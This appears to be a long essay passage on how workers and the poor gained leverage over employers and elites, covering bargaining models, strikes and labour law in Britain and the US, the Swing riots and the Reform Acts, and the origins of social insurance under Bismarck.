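Suppose that y is 100, b is 40 and β is 0.5. If the firm has no substitute for the worker, f is 0, the surplus is 60 and the wage is 70. Then suppose that a machine can do the same job for 50. The firm could buy it and keep the other 50, so f rises to 50, the surplus shrinks to 10 and the wage falls to 45. The worker is as productive as before but has lost more than a third of his pay. If the machine costs 40, the surplus is 0 and the firm will pay him no more than he could get elsewhere. If it costs less than 40, no wage suits both sides.

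Other workers can be substitutes too. If the firm can replace any one worker from the queue at the gate for 45, f is 55 and the wage is 42.5. If everyone stops work at once and the firm cannot find enough replacements, f goes back to 0 and each worker can hold out for 70 without having become more skilled. A strike fund also helps workers by raising b.

The economist John Hicks noticed in 1932 that, according to this formula, if both sides knew all these numbers, they would settle at once and nobody would strike. Strikes happen partly because each side misjudges how long the other can hold out, or wants a reputation for holding out. The formula also leaves out the police and the courts, which in practice greatly influenced b and f.

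### Where workers get their power

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two sources of workers' power in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright 2000). Associational power comes from forming collective organisations such as unions and parties, while structural power comes simply from workers' location in the economic system. Structural power can arise from tight labour markets or from a strategic position in a key industry, and the sociologist Beverly Silver later named these two kinds marketplace and workplace bargaining power in *Forces of Labor* (Silver 2003). Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, when unemployment is low or when they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when a stoppage at one point halts production over a much wider area.

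Workplace power can push f below zero. If one worker's absence also stops 100 worth of output elsewhere in the plant, f is −100 and the formula gives a wage of 120, more than he produces. No firm would pay that for long, but it would have good reason to settle quickly. Car workers in the 1930s had little marketplace power, because the assembly line needed few skills and millions of people were unemployed. According to a summary of Silver's work on the socialist website rs21, their power in the General Motors strikes of 1936–37 came from the line itself, where each task depended on the one before. A fairly small group could stop thousands of others.

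Silver notes that the concept of power is "largely missing from Polanyi", because he expected somebody at the top to abandon an unregulated market eventually, even if the people at the bottom had no effective bargaining power. She allows that his account of the 1930s gives popular movements some influence over the turn to fascism, communism or the New Deal. Marx, by contrast, thought industry strengthened workers as it exploited them, because it brought them together and made production depend on them.

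She uses this contrast to identify two kinds of labour unrest. Polanyi-type unrest is a backlash by workers whose trades are disappearing or whose employers and governments are abandoning an established bargain. Marx-type unrest comes from new working classes that grow stronger as an industry expands. When manufacturers moved to Brazil, South Africa and South Korea in search of cheap labour, they created workforces that built powerful unions there in the 1970s and 1980s. The two kinds can occur together, but workers in a dying trade have weaker prospects. They may have the greater grievance, but a strike gives them little leverage when employers have little need for their labour.

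Wright focused more on how employers respond to organised workers. He argued that employers do best when workers are unorganised and lose as unions gain strength, but that beyond some point stronger unions can benefit employers again by helping to train workers, restrain wage claims and win acceptance for new machinery. If so, employers would fight hardest against moderately strong unions. Wright illustrated this theoretical model with examples but did not test it systematically.

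### Coal miners and their critics

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell took the idea of workplace power furthest. He argued in *Carbon democracy* (2009) that coal gave workers a new kind of political power because so much energy moved along a few narrow routes, from the pit to the railway, the port and the factory. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries. They worked in pairs, largely unsupervised, and decided for themselves where to cut, so they were used to independence and had reason to defend it. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 led the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, to support labour reforms. In March 1890, as the conference he had called on labour standards was opening in Berlin, about 260,000 people went on strike in the coalfields of England and Wales.

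Mitchell argues that the threat of such stoppages helped push large employers and their allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage. Oil weakened the threat because it needs fewer workers per unit of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumps replace railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if a strike closes one port. Mitchell reports that American planners after the Second World War encouraged Europe's move to oil partly to weaken its coal miners.

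The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz disputes that oil replaced coal. The Pensive Quill (2025), reviewing his work, explains that oil rigs, tankers and cars needed steel from coal-fired furnaces, while open-cast coal mines needed oil. If there was no transition, it cannot have changed the balance of power between labour and the state. Fressoz is right about world consumption, but miners bargained with particular governments, and Britain employed far fewer miners in 1970 than in 1950. Their bargaining power depended on whether a strike could cut off the electricity supply. They still won large pay rises in 1972 and 1974, even though oil was already a major fuel, because most power stations burned coal. They lost the strike of 1984–85 after the government had built up coal stocks and the power stations had switched heavily to oil, while many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working.

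Another objection is that workers whom an employer needs have leverage only if they can actually stop work. One example is Fushun, a colliery in Manchuria that Japan ran for much of the first half of the twentieth century. According to WEAI, Columbia University's East Asian institute, the historian Victor Seow found that the mine still depended heavily on human labour despite its advanced machinery. Managers responded to this dependence with invasive controls over workers and ever higher output targets.

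Some of Mitchell's own evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers closed the K3 pumping station, which supplied fuel to the other stations on the pipeline, and let no petrol out for two weeks. The station was as good a choke point as any in a coalfield. The company surrounded the workers with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. When they marched on Baghdad, the police caught them at Fallujah and the authorities jailed their leaders.

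### British unions and the law

In Britain, too, the law at first took away leverage that workers had. In 1799 London's master millwrights petitioned Parliament against their journeymen, whose scarce skills let them demand higher pay. The government responded with a ban covering every trade, which Parliament revised in 1800. Under these Combination Acts, magistrates could jail workers for up to three months for uniting to seek better wages or shorter hours. Many unions survived by operating as friendly societies, which paid their members benefits in sickness and old age.

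In 1824 Francis Place, a London tailor, and Joseph Hume, a radical MP, guided the repeal of the Combination Acts through Parliament with little debate. Place believed that unions would fade away once they were legal. Strikes had not brought about the repeal, but a wave of them followed it, and in 1825 Parliament partly reversed itself. Workers could still combine over wages and hours, but vague offences such as "molestation" and "obstruction" made it risky to picket or pressure strikebreakers.

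Individual workers also faced prison under the master and servant laws if they left a job before their contract ended, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. In the 1860s and early 1870s, magistrates in England and Wales heard about ten thousand prosecutions a year. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in 2013 that prosecutions rose when demand for labour rose. Employers used the law to hold workers when they had the best chance of a better offer elsewhere. The courts therefore kept b in the formula down when the market would have raised it.

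The law began to change after 1867, when many working men in the towns gained the vote. That same year, judges ruled that the boilermakers' union could not recover money from an official who had kept it, because the union's rules restrained trade. The Trade Union Act of 1871 protected union funds, but a companion Act punished most picketing, and in 1872 a court jailed London gas stokers for conspiracy after a strike. Unions campaigned on the issue against candidates from both parties. In 1875 Benjamin Disraeli's new Conservative government legalised peaceful picketing and ended imprisonment for ordinary breach of contract. Gas and water workers, who had the greatest power to disrupt, could still go to prison if they broke their contracts knowing that a town was likely to lose its supply.

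Judges reopened the question in 1901. The Taff Vale Railway in South Wales had sued the railwaymen's union over a strike, and the House of Lords ruled that a union could be liable for losses its officials caused. The union paid £23,000 in damages plus heavy legal costs, and any large strike could now ruin the union that called it. Unions responded by joining the Labour Representation Committee, founded in 1900 to put working men into Parliament, and its affiliated membership more than doubled by 1903. It won 29 seats in the 1906 election, and many Liberals had also promised to reverse the judgment. The Liberal government first proposed a limited remedy, then gave way to the unions' version, which became the Trade Disputes Act of 1906 and barred such claims against unions. The Conservative majority in the Lords wrecked other Liberal bills that year but let this one through.

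Britain lost fewer working days to strikes between 1902 and 1906 than in the 1890s, so a wave of stoppages cannot explain the Act. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi offered a better explanation in his power resources theory, set out most fully in *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983). Employers' main resource is property, which gives them power even if they don't organise. Workers' main resources are their labour and their numbers, which count for little until unions and parties organise them. Once organised, workers can use votes to win what they would otherwise have to strike for. On this view, a fall in strikes can mean that workers have become stronger. Sweden had one of the highest strike rates in the world in the 1920s and one of the lowest after the Social Democrats established themselves in government in the 1930s.

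Korpi's theory fits Britain in 1906, where unions had built their membership and funds over decades of industrial conflict and then used them in an election. But the theory makes leverage harder to measure, because a strike and the absence of one can both count as signs of strength. The American case is a clearer test, because a strike wave, an election and a new law came within about a year of one another.

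### Who won the Wagner Act

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act after Senator Robert Wagner, required American employers to bargain with a union that a majority of their workers had chosen. It outlawed company unions, which employers controlled, and created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to enforce these rules. *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation* (Goldfield 1989) argues that strikes and radical organisations had a decisive influence on the Act that other scholars had missed. The political scientists Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold gave more weight to elections and officials. Their debate with Goldfield in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (Skocpol, Finegold and Goldfield 1990) centred on the timing of the Act.

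The strike figures below come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | Workers in strikes | Events in labour law |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 4.2 million | No lasting right to bargain; employers defeat the steel strike |
| 1933 | 1.2 million | Congress promises a right to organise, with weak enforcement |
| 1934 | 1.5 million | Wagner's first bill fails |
| 1935 | 1.1 million | The Wagner Act becomes law in July |
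| 1936 | 0.8 million | Many employers refuse to comply |
| 1937 | 1.9 million | The Supreme Court upholds the Act in April |

More workers went on strike in 1934 than in 1935, yet Wagner's bill did not pass until 1935, which suggests that strikes alone did not force Congress to act. Skocpol and Finegold pointed to the seats liberal Democrats gained in the November 1934 elections and to the failure of the National Industrial Recovery Act, the 1933 law that had promised a right to organise, as a recovery programme. Goldfield replied that the protests had themselves influenced the elections, and that the Wagner Act was already certain to pass when the Supreme Court struck down the recovery law. The Senate had approved Wagner's bill eleven days before the Court's decision, which supports his second point. But as Blanc points out in *Revisiting the Wagner Act & its Causes*, political support for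 the recovery programme had collapsed well before the Court ruled.

The gap between 1934 and 1935 is weaker evidence against Goldfield than it looks, because Congress often takes a year to respond to a crisis, and even in 1935 more than three times as many workers struck as in 1932. The comparison with 1919 is harder for him to answer. Nearly three times as many workers struck that year as in 1934, from a smaller workforce, and by Blanc's cautious estimates the main radical organisations had about 122,000 members in 1919, compared with 45,000 in 1934. Yet the federal government, which had supported unions during the First World War, turned against them. Goldfield held that the unrest of the 1930s was more threatening because wider social movements had joined it. Blanc replies that Goldfield has produced no figures to show this.

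Governments also made different choices within the same strike wave. In 1934 a huge textile workers' strike, mainly in the South, ended in defeat after at least fourteen people had died. Police killed strikers in Minneapolis too, but Governor Floyd Olson, who depended on union votes, sent troops who did not fire on them, and the truck drivers won. In San Francisco two strikers died before federal intervention helped the dockers reach a settlement. These cases make it hard to argue that unrest had ruled out repression. Strikers got better results where officials needed their votes, although officials would have had nothing to settle without the strikes.

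Goldfield also argued that the purpose of the Act was to control a militant movement. Its preamble describes strikes as obstructing commerce, but Blanc explains that Wagner's lawyers used this language because the Constitution allows Congress to regulate trade between states. The Act expressly protected the right to strike and had no penalties for strikers. Large companies opposed it almost unanimously, which suggests that it was not designed for their benefit. Before the strike wave began, Wagner had already insisted on union rights in the 1933 law. He wanted industrial peace, but thought it would come only when employers could no longer refuse to deal with unions. Some members of Congress may have found it easy to vote for the bill because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down.

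The Wagner Act did little for workers at first because employers expected it to be struck down. At the end of 1936, members of the United Auto Workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and soon stopped nearly all production at the country's largest car maker. Governor Frank Murphy sent troops to keep order but refused to use them to remove the strikers. The company recognised the union in February 1937, two months before the Supreme Court upheld the Act. Moody objects in *Worker insurgency and the New Deal* that Blanc gives too much credit to the Democrats and the state, and Flint is good evidence for that view. But a different governor could have ended the occupation by force, and the long growth in union membership began only once the law was secure. The strikes made labour a problem that Congress had to address and later helped to make the law effective, but they do not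 explain why Congress chose a law so favourable to unions.

The Act left out farm and domestic workers, who included roughly two-thirds of Black workers, because Wagner's side needed Southern Democrats' votes. Farm workers had some structural power at harvest time, since unpicked crops rot. But most Black Southerners could not vote, and Southern landowners had powerful allies in Congress.

### When replacement is cheap

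In 1938 the Supreme Court stated that employers could hire permanent replacements for workers who struck over pay. Strikers now risked losing their jobs for good, and firms could more easily recruit people to replace them. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 banned secondary boycotts, in which workers at other firms refused to handle an employer's goods in order to put pressure on it. Both changes made strikes less costly to employers. The NLRB held an average of more than 7,500 elections a year in the 1970s on whether workers wanted a union but, according to White (2026), has not held more than 2,000 in any year since 2009. Factory closures, imports and determined opposition from employers all contributed to the decline, so the changes in strike law cannot account for it alone.

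Workers with scarce skills may still lose a strike if their employer is willing to pay to replace them. When American air traffic controllers struck illegally in 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers kept a reduced service going, and the government spent years training a new workforce. The strikers were right that replacing them would be slow and expensive, but they underestimated how much expense the government would accept.

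Britain's handloom weavers had far less bargaining power than the spinners behind the ten-hour campaign, whose machines could not run without them. If the weavers stopped work, the merchants could send their yarn to someone else or to a factory. There were more than two hundred thousand weavers in the 1820s, and their earnings fell by more than half between 1815 and the early 1830s. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers were already pulling down pay before the power loom destroyed the trade. John Fielden, the mill owner who later carried the ten-hour bill, tried in 1835 to get Parliament to regulate weavers' wages, but failed.

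Silver warns against assuming that a new technology must end workers' power. The assembly line gave workers the means to stop a whole company, although observers in the early twentieth century had expected it to destroy unions because it replaced skilled craftsmen with people whom a firm could train in days. But the line still needed someone at every station. New technology can restore the leverage it takes from an older trade only if people remain costly to replace in some of the new work, and they would not be if AI could do that work more cheaply too.

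## Fear of revolt and the extension of the vote

Workers who are easy to replace gain little by striking, but they can still destroy property. Farm labourers across southern England burned their employers' barns in 1830, and in 1832 Parliament changed the rules for electing the House of Commons for the first time in nearly two centuries. If fear of people like these labourers helped bring about reform, people can have leverage even when nobody needs their work.

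The best-known theory of how this happens comes from Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* They later received a share of the economics prize for research on how institutions form (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). They wanted to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, when poor voters were likely to tax the rich. Elites who feared a crowd could have paid it to disperse instead.

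### Why a promise is not enough

Acemoglu (2019), in *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization*, sets out a simple version of the theory. A rich elite governs a poor majority, whom he calls the citizens. They have no vote, but they can overthrow the government, and it is worth their while to do so if

θ > μ

Here θ is the elite's share of national income, and μ is the share of national income that a revolt would destroy for good. Without a revolt, the citizens receive the remaining 1 − θ, and after one they divide all of the surviving 1 − μ.

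Suppose national income is 100 and θ is 0.6, so the citizens have 40. If μ is 0.5, a revolt would leave them with 50, so they are better off rebelling. If μ is 0.7, it would leave them with 30, so the elite can ignore them. The citizens are equally poor in both cases, but the elite has to offer them something only in the first, because revolt costs less.

The difficulty of revolting changes from year to year. Most of the time citizens are scattered and cannot act together, so a revolt is hopeless. Occasionally a bad harvest, a lost war or news of a revolution abroad brings them onto the streets. The elite would like to pay them until the danger passes, but the citizens know that the payments will stop once they have gone home.

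To see how much this matters, suppose that μ is 0.5 in a crisis and that the tax the citizens would choose moves 15 of the 100 to them. If the elite pays this only in crisis years, its promise is worth as much to the citizens as a steady yearly income of

40 + 15 × (1 − β(1 − q))

where q is the chance that any given year brings a crisis, and β is the value people put on next year's income compared with this year's. If q is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the promise is worth 42.85. A revolt is worth 50, so the citizens turn the promise down. With the vote they could set the tax themselves every year and have 55, so they accept that instead. The vote costs the elite more than occasional payments would, but occasional payments would not prevent the revolt.

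If crises came in eight years out of ten, the promise would be worth 52.3 and the elite could keep its power. A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because its constant pressure makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance before it became a democracy. An elite might also keep paying in quiet years because it fears the next crisis. Acemoglu shows that this can avert some revolts, but the temptation to stop paying limits how much the elite can credibly offer.

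Elites can also use force. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that they concede democracy when repression is costly enough and nobody believes their promises. The example shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Conceding the vote would cost the elite at least 15 every year, while repression has a cost only in a crisis. With one crisis every ten years, even losing its whole income of 60 each time would equal a steady loss of only 11.4 a year, so this elite would choose repression. Unless the elite doubts that its soldiers will obey, the theory produces democracy only if crises are frequent enough to make repression a regular expense but rare enough to make promises worthless.

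Inequality gives citizens more to gain from a revolt, but it also gives the elite more reason to repress them, because a poorer majority would vote for higher taxes. Acemoglu concludes that democracy is most likely where inequality is moderate.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In 1830, scattered farm labourers united against threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five. Riots began in Kent in August and spread across the south and east. Labourers smashed machines, burned haystacks and demanded money, and many farmers received threatening letters signed with the invented name Captain Swing.

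Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, measured how much threshing machines contributed to the riots of 1830–32. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys from 1800 to 1830 to locate the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without. This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew mostly on lighter soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but they had not had more unrest before then.

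By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The records missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one, only 36 had appeared in the advertisements, so each recorded machine probably represents several others. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

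Machines had about a third as much effect on rioting in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those farther away. A labourer who could find work in a mill had less reason to stay and fight, even though the same option would have strengthened his position in bargaining over wages. Machines also had a larger effect where enclosure had taken away common land, though Caprettini and Voth treat both comparisons as suggestive.

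The rioters won some wage increases, and some farmers put their machines away. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the affected areas then had decades of slower growth in patents and the use of new technology, but the published article does not repeat this finding. The government sent in the army, and courts passed 252 death sentences. Most were commuted, but the government hanged 19 men and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

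### The Reform Act of 1832

At most 3 percent of the English population could vote in 1830. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs of their own, while "rotten boroughs" with a few dozen voters elected two each. In November, with the riots at their height, Earl Grey formed a Whig government committed to limited reform. His bill passed its main Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. He then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill.

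Most of the Swing riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses this timing to estimate how the riots affected the results. It maps 2,818 riots and counts those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. The average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Each additional riot near a constituency raised their share there by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for past support for the Whigs, local patronage and the kinds of work people did.

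Two checks make it less likely that the riots simply happened in places that already favoured the Whigs. The number of riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots fifty to seventy-five kilometres away had no clear effect. Aidt and Franck say that their basic estimate explains about half of the Whig gain, but by their own figures it accounts for a rise from 42.9 to 48.1 percent, which is less than two-fifths of the gain. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain all of it. The riots probably helped the Whigs, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

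The election was only one of the obstacles to reform. The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and Grey resigned the following May when the king would not help him overcome the Lords. Protests spread through the industrial towns. Middle-class reformers could point to these crowds, and they could also withhold money. They threatened to stop paying taxes, and Francis Place, who had helped to get unions legalised, urged people to demand gold from the banks. The Duke of Wellington failed to form a Tory government, and the king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. The Tory lords then gave way to keep their majority.

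In a later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied how individual MPs voted in March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part, while violent unrest had some influence in urban areas but none in rural ones. Fear of the farm labourers' Captain Swing riots may therefore have swayed rural voters more than sitting MPs.

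The Act gave the vote to men whose homes in the towns were worth at least £10 a year, and to better-off tenants in the counties. The electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, but the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. This is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model. They acknowledge that, in the model, giving the vote to a minority of the citizens is useless as a commitment, because the poor still cannot set taxes. They suggest adding a middle class, which would make the model fit Grey's intentions better. He told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

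The poor had frightened the elite into sharing power with somebody else, and the reformed Parliament soon passed the New Poor Law.

### Luddites, Chartists and the second Reform Act

Britain had several other periods of unrest in these years, and many of them ended in repression.

| Years | Unrest | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| 1811–16 | Luddites break textile machines | Troops, hangings and a death penalty for frame-breaking |
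| 1819 | Mass meetings demand reform | Cavalry attack a crowd at Peterloo in Manchester; new limits on meetings and the press |
| 1830–32 | Swing riots, then protests in towns | Harsh sentences for the labourers; votes for the middle class |
| 1838–48 | Chartist petitions, strikes and an armed rising | Arrests and troops; no votes |
| 1866–67 | Reform League demonstrations | Votes for many working men in towns |

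The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and the North who attacked machines, and sometimes the men who owned them, over pay and lost work. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a time. But small bands acting at night could not threaten the government, which sent about 12,000 troops. In January 1813 seventeen men were hanged at York. Within a few years, the Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed cloth with heavy hand shears, had lost much of their work to machines.

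Acemoglu and Robinson include the Luddites in the unrest that led up to the 1832 Reform Act, but a gap of about sixteen years makes a direct link doubtful. The Luddites may have had more effect on union law. Advocates of repealing the Combination Acts argued that banning unions drove workers into secrecy and violence, and people who remembered the machine-breaking had reason to take them seriously.

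Chartism grew out of workers' anger at the New Poor Law and at the Reform Act of 1832, which had excluded them from the vote. The People's Charter of 1838 demanded the vote for every man, a secret ballot, equal electoral districts, annual elections, pay for MPs and an end to the rule that MPs must own property. In November 1839 soldiers killed about twenty Chartists at Newport, in Wales. In 1842 about 3.3 million people signed a petition for the Charter, several times the number who could vote, but the Commons refused to hear the petitioners by 287 votes to 49. When the movement gathered again in London in 1848, tens of thousands of men volunteered as special constables to hold it back. Many came from the middle class, which had gained the vote in 1832. A second Reform Act was easier to resist because the middle class no longer needed the workers' support.

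Five of the Charter's six points had become law by 1918, though this does not prove that the Chartists were responsible. They did leave behind experienced organisers, some of whom joined the Reform League in the 1860s. Reform itself may have encouraged more organising. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that places which gained representation in 1832 went on to petition Parliament more. During the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to give better-off workers the vote to prevent a revival of radicalism. Most MPs opposed this because they saw no need for it after Chartism's defeat. This fits the theory that elites share power only while they fear revolt.

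Parliament took up electoral reform again in 1866, after an economic slump. A Liberal bill failed, and that July a crowd tore down the railings of Hyde Park when police shut the Reform League out. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, then introduced his own bill. In May 1867 the League defied a government ban and met in the park. Less than two weeks later, Disraeli accepted an amendment that greatly increased the number of new voters. The electorate rose from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and working men became a majority of voters in the towns.

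The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb gave more weight to party competition, and argued that Disraeli hoped the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the Act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where the party was strong. The election result proves little, because Disraeli could have hoped for gratitude and been wrong. The figures are better evidence against Himmelfarb, especially because Disraeli also limited the transfer of seats from counties to towns. He seems to have expected reform whoever was in office, and wanted his own party to write it. But the unrest, in which railings were broken, was far from a revolution. Public pressure made it hard for either party to drop reform, and competition between them explains why the final Act went further than the Liberal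 bill the Conservatives had helped to defeat.

### Elites with something to gain

Other scholars doubt that the elite was giving in at all. In 2004 the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that many members of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would produce better government. A candidate who needs 500 votes can win them with jobs and favours, but one who needs 50,000 cannot afford to and does better to offer something that serves everyone, such as a sewer. As towns grew and cholera spread, members of the elite who paid for the favours but received none had good reason to vote for this change, even if they did not fear a revolt. Acemoglu presents this as a serious alternative to his own account.

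The theory explains the later growth of spending on public health better than it explains the first Reform Act of 1832. After the Act, 123 constituencies still had fewer than a thousand voters, and bribery remained common for decades. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found in 2010 that giving small ratepayers the vote in town elections at first held down spending on improvements such as sewers, because these new voters would have had to pay for them.

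The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that the main demand for democracy comes from newly rich groups, not from the poor. Merchants and manufacturers with growing fortunes but no vote fear that the people who control the state will take their property. They found that since 1820 countries with more unequal incomes were more likely to democratise, while those with more unequal landholding were less likely to. Ansell and Samuels read income inequality mainly as a sign that a new commercial class is growing.

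This fits 1832 very well, since most of those who gained the vote belonged to that class. But it does not explain why people who already had the vote later shared it with workers who might tax them. Lord Elcho, a Liberal opponent of reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich." Fear of unrest is more useful for explaining the later reforms, and it may also explain why the old elite listened to the manufacturers in 1832. Aidt, Leon and colleagues write in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats regularly led to early concessions in Britain, elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe, and in more recent African transitions.

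### What the vote bought

If the vote is a lasting promise of redistribution, government spending should rise after people gain it. The economic historian Peter Lindert found that this depended on who the new voters were. Poor relief in England and Wales fell from more than 2 percent of national income around 1820, when landowners controlled Parliament, to about 1 percent by the 1840s, after the middle class had gained the vote. In *Growing Public* (2004), he compared about twenty countries between 1880 and 1930. Countries where a larger share of adults voted tended to spend more on pensions, relief and other social programmes, but those that let only a propertied minority vote spent no more on them than autocracies did. Spending was still modest in 1930, when Germany spent the largest share of national income, just under 5 percent.

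Acemoglu and Robinson point to Britain, where taxes rose from 8.12 percent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 percent in 1927. They also write that the tax share more than doubled in the thirty years after 1870 and then doubled again, which cannot be true if those figures are right. Much of the 1927 revenue also went to interest on First World War debt. Schooling is better evidence. About 40 percent of ten-year-olds were in school in 1870, when Parliament first committed itself to providing education for all, and practically all were by 1900. But Prussia had put most of its children in school much earlier without being a democracy.

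The effect on inequality is harder to establish. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has everything. One set of estimates for England and Wales puts it at 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson link the fall to the new voters, but most of it came before the Liberal governments of 1906–14 introduced pensions and social insurance, and the historian Charles Feinstein doubted that inequality had changed so much. Acemoglu and Robinson's later paper with Naidu and others, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), found that democracies collect more tax but that democracy has no consistent effect on inequality.

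The clearest evidence of what people gained from the vote comes from women's suffrage in the United States. States gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so the economist Grant Miller could compare what happened after each change. He reported in 2008 that state legislators began voting differently within about a year, and that local spending on public health rose by roughly a third. Health workers went door to door teaching families how to prevent infection. Child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 a year across the country. The fall was confined to infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, which makes general prosperity a much less likely cause.

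These women had not threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably explain why women gained the vote in Britain, and argue that this fits their theory because women's votes had little effect on redistribution. Miller's results make that defence harder to accept, since women's votes quickly shifted public spending and saved the lives of many children, the people with the least power. Like the mill children, they gained through someone else's leverage, because politicians now had to worry about their mothers' votes.

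That worry could fade. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for the care of mothers and babies, partly because members expected women to vote together and punish its opponents. By the end of the decade, women clearly did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the funding end in 1929.

### When votes have force

In France, an elite took the vote back from many men, which the model assumes cannot happen. The revolution of 1848 brought in universal male suffrage, but a law of 1850 removed 2.8 million men from the rolls, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. He restored the right to vote, then had his officials manage the elections. British voters were open to pressure too, because until 1872 they had to declare their choice in public, where a landlord or employer could hear it. The Chartists had demanded a secret ballot for that reason.

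In the German Empire, all men over twenty-five could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but parliament could not appoint ministers, the Kaiser chose the chancellor whatever the election result, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. Parliamentary government came only after military defeat in 1918, when parts of the army were in revolt and the old rulers could no longer rely on force. People without a vote that matters can put this kind of pressure on their rulers only if they can revolt without suffering more than they are willing to bear, and if the rulers cannot easily put the revolt down. Where people cannot revolt, they depend on elections that can remove those who govern.

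## Why states and employers accepted social insurance

Between 1883 and 1889, Otto von Bismarck's government in Germany created the first national system of social insurance, although voters could not remove him as chancellor. Social insurance is compulsory, publicly organised insurance against sickness, accident, old age and, later, unemployment. Britain followed with pensions in 1908 and insurance in 1911. Both governments needed fit recruits, competitive industries and people who would accept their rule, though neither was facing a revolution. Such needs can lead a ruler to protect people who make no threats, because the ruler would still lose something by neglecting them.

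| Law | People covered | Who paid | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1883, sickness | Workers in mines, factories and workshops | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Medical care; half pay for up to 13 weeks |
| Germany 1884, accidents | Workers in mines, factories and some other dangerous trades | Employers | Two-thirds of earnings for total disability, after 13 weeks |
| Germany 1889, disability and old age | Most wage earners, including farm workers and servants | Workers and employers equally, with a state subsidy | Disability pension; old-age pension from 70 |
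| Britain 1908, old age | Poor people over 70 who passed a character test | Taxpayers | Up to 5s a week |
| Britain 1911, sickness | Manual workers, and other employees earning up to £160 a year | For a man, 4d a week from him, 3d from his employer, 2d from the state | A doctor; 10s a week for men, for up to 26 weeks |
| Britain 1911, unemployment | About 2¼ million workers in seven trades | 2½d a week each from worker and employer; the state added a third | 7s a week for up to 15 weeks a year |

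### Insurance and the ban on socialists

Bismarck had first tried to suppress the socialist movement. After two attempts on the Kaiser's life in 1878, neither by the Social Democrats, the Reichstag (the national parliament) banned socialist associations, meetings and newspapers. Socialists could still stand for election. According to Circolo Rosselli Milano's *Why the early German socialists opposed the world’s first modern welfare state*, the movement kept growing although its unions were illegal and many of its leaders were in exile, so Bismarck turned to insurance as a subtler way to weaken it. He also kept the ban, which lasted until 1890.

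Bismarck later told the journalist William Dawson that he had meant "to bribe the working classes, or shall I say, to win them over", as quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group. In 1889 he told the Reichstag that 700,000 small pensioners would be valuable to the Empire, because people who otherwise had little to lose would have a pension to lose.

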